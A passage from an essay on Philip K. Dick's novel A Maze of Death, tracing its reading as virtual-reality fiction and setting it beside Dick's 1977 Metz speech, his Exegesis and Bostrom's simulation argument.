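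The book's more distinctive innovation is how the characters design their world. Clarke's players pick an adventure and Dick's Martians pick furniture, whereas the crew of the Persus 9 give a computer a set of premises and then have to live in whatever follows from them. None of the other six works has anything quite like this. It explains how people can design a world and still find it strange and, in this case, lethal. The planted memories are less original, because Dick had already written about a company that sells false memories of a trip to Mars in "We Can Remember It for You Wholesale" (1966). In *A Maze of Death*, they instead keep the crew from knowing that they have just entered a simulation.

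Dick also hides the simulation from the reader. In chapter 1, Ben Tallchief plays a "visrecord" of *The Lord of the Rings*, which fills the wall with three-dimensional figures, and the wizard Gandalf seems to speak to him directly. Tallchief switches it off because he has real things to do. He tells the vanished Gandalf that he exists only in men's minds, and that the transfer to Delmak-O comes from a Deity "who is completely real". Dick waits another fourteen chapters to reveal that the Deity and the transfer are also fictions, made up by a computer.

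A Maze of Death does not follow the later convention that a character who dies in a virtual world also dies in the real one. The fourteen people who die on Delmak-O wake up in the real world, needing painkillers. SF Encyclopedia calls the convention a widespread cliché that is hard to justify logically.

### How readers came to call it virtual reality

Few people can have read the book when it first came out. The editor David Hartwell said that most of Doubleday's 1970 edition was accidentally pulped, and that only library and review copies were distributed. A paperback followed in July 1971, and French and Dutch translations in 1972.

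Dick does not seem to have thought of the novel as being about computers. In a later comment on his books, he said that it contained "endless parallel realities arranged spatially". By the early 1990s, readers could call such stories "virtual reality". Christopher Lishka, writing from an address at CERN, the European physics laboratory, told an internet forum about virtual worlds that his favourite virtual reality story was Dick's "The Maze of Death". He got the title slightly wrong and said little more for fear of spoiling the story. Replying on 25 February, Knutsen (1992), in *The Best Virtual Reality Stories*, added *Ubik* and remarked that even saying it involves virtual reality gives away quite a bit. The two messages show that some enthusiasts were reading *A Maze of Death* as virtual-reality fiction only about a decade after the phrase appeared, though they are too few to establish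 the book's wider reputation.

Scholars also came to use the term "virtual reality". In her 2009 study of Dick, Lejla Kucukalic treats the planet as a computer-generated virtual reality that the crew created. She contrasts the novel's two artificial settings, the planet and the ship, with the nearly deserted natural landscapes of *Martian Time-Slip* and *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*.

Reviewers now routinely describe the novel in terms of simulation. Fifty Books Project (2022) says the crew enter computer-generated scenarios to relieve the tedium, and their resentment comes out in the simulation. The reviewer does not count the novel among Dick's best, partly because of that twist. An essay on Techgnosis groups the novel with *Ubik* and *Palmer Eldritch*, and describes Dick's characters as receiving information from beyond "the local simulation". It treats the three books as evidence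 that Dick's religious visions of 1974 came from his own imagination. The grouping is apt, but "simulation" is a loose term for all three worlds, because only one of them runs on a computer.

The May 2024 version of the SF Encyclopedia entry discusses *Eye in the Sky* and mentions *Palmer Eldritch*, but omits *Ubik* and *A Maze of Death*. The omission of *A Maze of Death* is odd because the novel meets the entry's ordinary definition of virtual reality, while *Eye in the Sky* meets only the broader one, which covers any secondary world that a character can act in. The omission is most likely an oversight. Knutsen's worry about spoilers doesn't seem to explain it, since the entry lists *1899*, a television series whose hidden simulation is its main surprise.

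### *1899* and the question of influence

*1899*, which Netflix released in 2022, is the later work that most resembles Dick's novel. Its characters are migrants on a steamship bound for America. In the final episode one of them, Maura, wakes in 2099 on a spaceship where the others are lying in pods, and the steamship turns out to have been a simulation. As on Delmak-O, people who share an artificial world have forgotten that they are aboard a spacecraft, and at least one of them helped make the simulation. The spacecraft's name also appears inside both simulations. In Dick's novel it appears as a tattoo, and in *1899* the spaceship *Prometheus* has the same name as a missing steamship that the passengers find.

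The clues in *A Maze of Death* are leftovers from the ship, and they make sense only to someone who already remembers it. Jantje Friese and Baran bo Odar, who created *1899*, instead wanted some viewers to work out the answer early. In Netflix Tudum's *‘1899’ Ending Explained* (2022), they point out a cabin numbered 1011, which is binary code, and a digital glitch in a passenger's arm about ten minutes into the first episode.

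Friese and Odar say that they researched games and simulations, and Odar mentions enjoying the puzzles in the television series *Lost*. Neither mentions Dick. They could easily have come across the novel, which has been available in German since 1974, but that is poor evidence of influence. By 2022, dozens of films had used shared simulations, and any writer could have put one on a spaceship without having heard of the Persus 9.

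The same caution applies to other starship stories. The holodeck in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, which began in 1987, is a computer-run recreation room for a crew on a long voyage, much like Dick's "escape toy", but its users enter it physically and usually know where they are. In Robert J. Sawyer's *The Downloaded* (2024), astronauts live in a simulated world while their frozen bodies supposedly travel to Proxima Centauri, and they emerge after five hundred years to find that they never left Earth. Writers have an obvious reason to give characters on a long voyage somewhere else to go, so these stories could resemble each other without a common source.

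## The novel beside the simulation argument, from Dick's 1977 speech to 2026

In 1977, seven years after *A Maze of Death* came out, Dick told an audience at a science-fiction conference in Metz, France, that they were living in something like Delmak-O. His speech was titled "If You Find This World Bad, You Should See Some of the Others". Open Culture's *Philip K. Dick Theorizes The Matrix in 1977* quotes his central claim, that "we are living in a computer-programmed reality". He said the only clue people have is that now and then a variable changes and something in the world alters. When this happens, he said, people feel déjà vu and an alternative world branches off.

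Dick opened by saying that his subject might not exist, but he told his listeners several times that he was serious. A series of visions in 1974, after dental surgery, had persuaded him that some of his fiction was literally true. Open Culture reports that he cited *The Man in the High Castle* and *Flow My Tears, the Policeman Said*, which he believed were based on scraps of his memory of a slave state. *A Maze of Death* fits the speech less well, because its characters programmed their world themselves and can wake up in another. Still, the clue he describes appears on Delmak-O, in the river that Ignatz Thugg does not remember.

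### The novel in Dick's private notes

Dick made more use of the novel in the Exegesis, the journal of more than eight thousand pages in which he tried, from 1974 until his death in 1982, to explain his visions. In *In Pursuit of Valis* (1991), a selection that his biographer Lawrence Sutin edited and dated, Dick repeatedly lists his novels as instalments of one true story. In an entry from about 1977, he describes the contribution of *A Maze of Death* as a "simulated world fabricated by us, to escape an intolerable actuality". A little further on, he says that the book supports the idea of "voluntary forgetting". In an entry of October 1978, he also credits it with the ideas that people's memories may be false and that a whole population may fail to perceive something that is really there.

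He also decided in 1978 that *Eye in the Sky*, *Time Out of Joint*, *Palmer Eldritch*, *Ubik* and *A Maze of Death* were the same novel written five times. In all of them, he said, people lie unconscious together and hallucinate a world. He believed this was everyone's actual condition and that the hidden reality was ancient Rome.

According to the blog The World Dick Made, Dick compared the ship's computer to the Logos, the divine word or reason, in the summer of 1977. The blog's summary of his journal, *The Exegesis*, reports that in 1978 he compared the computer to Zebra, his name for a divine being camouflaged in the world.

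The same blog says that *A Maze of Death* illustrates another of Dick's ideas, that we constructed our reality and left ourselves clues so we would not get trapped in it. The closest passage in *In Pursuit of Valis* describes a creator who enters his own creation, gives up his memory, and relies on clues he has planted to bring it back. Dick's example there is *Ubik*, in which messages from outside arrive as tawdry advertisements. *Ubik* is the better example because, although the crew of the Persus 9 built their world and forgot it, nobody planted the tattoo or the tench to help them remember.

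By October 1980, Dick preferred to think that a deceiver had made the false world. He wrote that we do not generate it ourselves, "unless it's a maze that we ourselves built and then fell into", which he said always remained possible.

### Bostrom's argument

Dick argued from visions and from coincidences between his life and his books. In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?", which argues from numbers. According to the abstract on *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom's website about the debate, at least one of these claims is true:

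1. The human species is very likely to die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, at which it would have enormously more computing power.
2. Any posthuman civilisation is extremely unlikely to run many simulations of its own evolutionary history.
3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

Bostrom says on the site that we lack grounds for ruling out any of these. The simulation argument therefore differs from the simulation hypothesis, which is the claim that our world is a simulation.

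The argument assumes that a suitable computer program could be conscious, and it rests on a formula for the fraction of people with human-type experiences who are simulated:

f_sim = (f_P × N × H) / (f_P × N × H + H)

Here f_sim is the fraction of people who are simulated, and f_P is the fraction of civilisations at our level that survive to become posthuman. N is the average number of simulations of its ancestors that a posthuman civilisation runs, and H is the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman. The numerator therefore counts the simulated people per civilisation, and the denominator adds the unsimulated ones. Bostrom also splits N into f_I, the fraction of posthuman civilisations interested in running such simulations, and N_I, the average number that those civilisations run, so N = f_I × N_I.

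Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred survives, that one in ten of the survivors is interested, and that each interested one runs a million simulations. N is then 100,000. If H is 100 billion, there are on average 100 trillion simulated people for every 100 billion unsimulated ones, so f_sim is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. H cancels out, so its value doesn't affect the result. f_sim falls to about 1% if only one civilisation in ten million survives, or if one in a hundred survives but only one survivor in a million is interested. These two cases correspond to the first and second claims. Whenever neither claim holds, f_sim is close to 100%.

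Bostrom needs a principle of indifference to get from this fraction to a belief about oneself. Under this principle, if 99.9% of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and nothing distinguishes you from the rest, you should be 99.9% confident that you are simulated.

The philosopher David Chalmers broadly accepts the argument but corrects it in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, which accompany his 2022 book. He notes that the formula assumes every simulation contains a civilisation's whole population before the posthuman stage, although many would probably be smaller. He thinks this matters little if the numbers are large enough. A more serious problem is that the formula leaves out some unsimulated beings with human-type experiences, such as robots or later humans, who might outnumber the simulated ones. He also thinks Bostrom should add several possible obstacles to his list,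 including that conscious simulated beings are impossible or that simulators avoid making them.

### Counting the people on Delmak-O

In *Reality+*, Chalmers calls people who enter a simulation from outside "biosims" and simulated minds "pure sims". The crew of the Persus 9 are biosims, whereas Bostrom's formula counts pure sims, like most of the people in Galouye's *Simulacron-3*.

The difference matters because a computer can easily multiply simulated minds, whereas each outside participant needs a brain. The crew could run a thousand worlds and still number fourteen, all unsimulated. If nobody else on Delmak-O has a mind, f_sim for the Persus 9 is zero.

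An argument about outside participants could be based on counting lives instead of minds. The abstract of "Innocence Lost", on *The Simulation Argument*, says that we may well be living simulated lives even if computers cannot be conscious. Fusion shows how one brain could live many simulated lives, since the crew begin each world with a new past. If all fourteen had entered thirty worlds, they would have lived 420 simulated lives and 14 real ones, so about 97% of their lives would be simulated.

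But the 97% figure is misleading, because most of those lives would be very short. Morley's rate is one simulated day to twelve on the ship, so if the crew spent half of all ship time in fusion, only one day in thirteen of their experience, or about 8%, would be simulated. Someone who wonders "Am I in a simulation now?" is asking about a moment, so the 8% seems more relevant. Fusion makes ship time pass quickly because the crew experience so little of it, which also means there are few moments when they could be mistaken about where they are.

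The numbers change again if the computer's characters have minds. Fred Gossim, the engineer at the kibbutz, behaves like a person, but so can a character in a dream, and the crew jointly project the world he lives in. The novel leaves open whether the computer runs a complete mind for him or only supplies his side of the conversation.

If Gossim and others like him are conscious, the novel comes much closer to Bostrom's argument. Thirty worlds with twenty such people each would contain 600 simulated minds, compared with the crew's fourteen, so about 98% of all minds would be simulated. A reader applying the book to the real world should then identify with Gossim, not Mary Morley, and could not hope to wake up on a ship. Gossim's consciousness would also undermine Milton Babble's defence of fusion as a harmless outlet for hatred, because Gossim would presumably cease to exist whenever a world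 collapsed.

### The player who has forgotten the game

The novel better illustrates an older worry, that a person's experiences might all be false without anything in them to show it. Descartes raised this worry about dreams, and later philosophers raised it about a brain in a vat that receives its experiences from a computer. Gordon McCabe's *Universe creation on a computer* (2005) describes a version very close to fusion, in which a whole life on Earth in the twentieth and twenty-first centuries is a virtual reality game played on a distant planet in the far future. The game suppresses the players' memories and supplies those of their characters, so they do not remember deciding to play. McCabe stresses that the players may be willing.

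He replies first to versions in which the false world matches the real one in every detail. People in such a world could study their own brains and learn how real brains work. If they found that nobody could feed a brain a convincing false world, they would know they were not in one.

This reply does not work against the forgotten game, because the game's world can have different laws from the real one. On Delmak-O, prayers get answers because the crew told the computer that God exists. A colonist who studied prayer carefully would learn about the crew's premises but nothing reliable about the universe of the Persus 9. McCabe can say only that the forgotten game also assumes it is possible to replace someone's memories or to feed a person false experiences from birth. He admits that this is hard to settle from inside, because experiments in a false world might tell us nothing about what is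 possible outside it.

The forgotten game describes a scenario that a person could not rule out, but unlike Bostrom's argument, it gives no reason to think the scenario probable. The same is true of the novel, because one crew on one ship is no evidence of how common such crews are.

McCabe also rejects Bostrom's hypothesis, arguing that a digital simulation of a physical system does not bring that system into existence, so nobody can live inside one. If he is right, Gossim has no mind and we cannot be simulated minds. The crew would still have minds, because their brains are physical.

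### Evidence from inside

Chalmers uses the term "sim signs" for features of experience that suggest a simulation. A perfect simulation would have none, because its inhabitants would see exactly what they would see in an unsimulated world. In an imperfect one, events that would be less likely in an unsimulated world are evidence of the simulation. Delmak-O is a very imperfect simulation, but the colonists still fail to recognise it as one.

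Suppose a colonist is 98% sure that Delmak-O is an ordinary colony, and gives a 1% chance each to Frazer's theory of a mental hospital and to a simulation. The colonist then discovers that everyone has the same unexplained tattoo. If the chance of this is one in a thousand in an ordinary colony, but one in ten in either the hospital or the simulation, Bayes' rule now gives each explanation a probability of about a third. The tattoo has made the ordinary colony much less likely, but it doesn't help the colonist choose between the hospital and the simulation. That would take evidence that the hospital could not easily explain.

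The signs over the Building come closer to this, since a hospital would have trouble making each visitor read a different word. But drugs or madness could still explain them, and Frazer already believes that the colonists are insane. The signs are evidence only because the colonists compare what they see, since a lone visitor who read "Winery" would have noticed nothing odd about the sign.

Bostrom expects real simulators to do better. In a passage that McCabe quotes, he imagines a simulator that tracks people's beliefs and fills in microscopic detail when someone is about to look. Something like this may happen when Morley puts the miniature building under a microscope, but the stamp he finds only makes the planet seem more suspicious.

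Physicists have looked for flaws of a different sort. One paper listed on *The Simulation Argument* proposes that a simulated universe might show occasional glitches and small drifts in the laws of nature. Another considers a universe simulated on a grid, which would make some directions in space behave slightly differently from others. Bostrom comments that even early simulators would probably use shortcuts that hid such distortions. If so, a clear flaw could be much stronger evidence for a simulation than finding none would be against it.

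The tench episode also suggests that the search itself could be dangerous. In "The Termination Risks of Simulation Science" (2018), which Bostrom's site summarises, the philosopher Preston Greene argues against experiments to find out whether we live in a simulation. A successful experiment might defeat the simulation's purpose, and the simulators might then shut it down. Greene thinks that philosophical reasoning about probabilities is safer, since people in unsimulated worlds can do it too. Similarly, Delmak-O survives all the colonists' theorising but ends when they put a direct question to the tench. However, no one outside decides to switch it off, and the crew wake up with a headache when it ends, whereas simulated minds would not wake up at all.

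### Who cites the novel

Few writers in this debate seem to cite *A Maze of Death*. *The Simulation Argument* lists fiction that depicts simulations, including *The Matrix*, Greg Egan's *Permutation City* and Galouye's novel. It also mentions "many stories by Philip K. Dick" without naming any. McCabe introduces his forgotten game without mentioning Dick, and Chalmers's appendix on Bostrom's argument names neither Dick nor the novel. Open Culture connects Dick with the modern debate through the Metz speech and the two novels he cited there. Of the works discussed here, only Dick's notes and The World Dick Made, which summarises them, use *A Maze of Death* as a model of the real world.

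These are only a few texts from more than twenty years of debate, and others may well cite the novel, particularly popular books on the simulation hypothesis such as Rizwan Virk's. The speech probably gets more attention because it states the hypothesis in one sentence, whereas anyone who cites the novel for this purpose has to give away the ending. The novel's crew live outside the simulation they take part in, but this is a less likely reason, because Bostrom's list includes *The Matrix*, whose hero does too.
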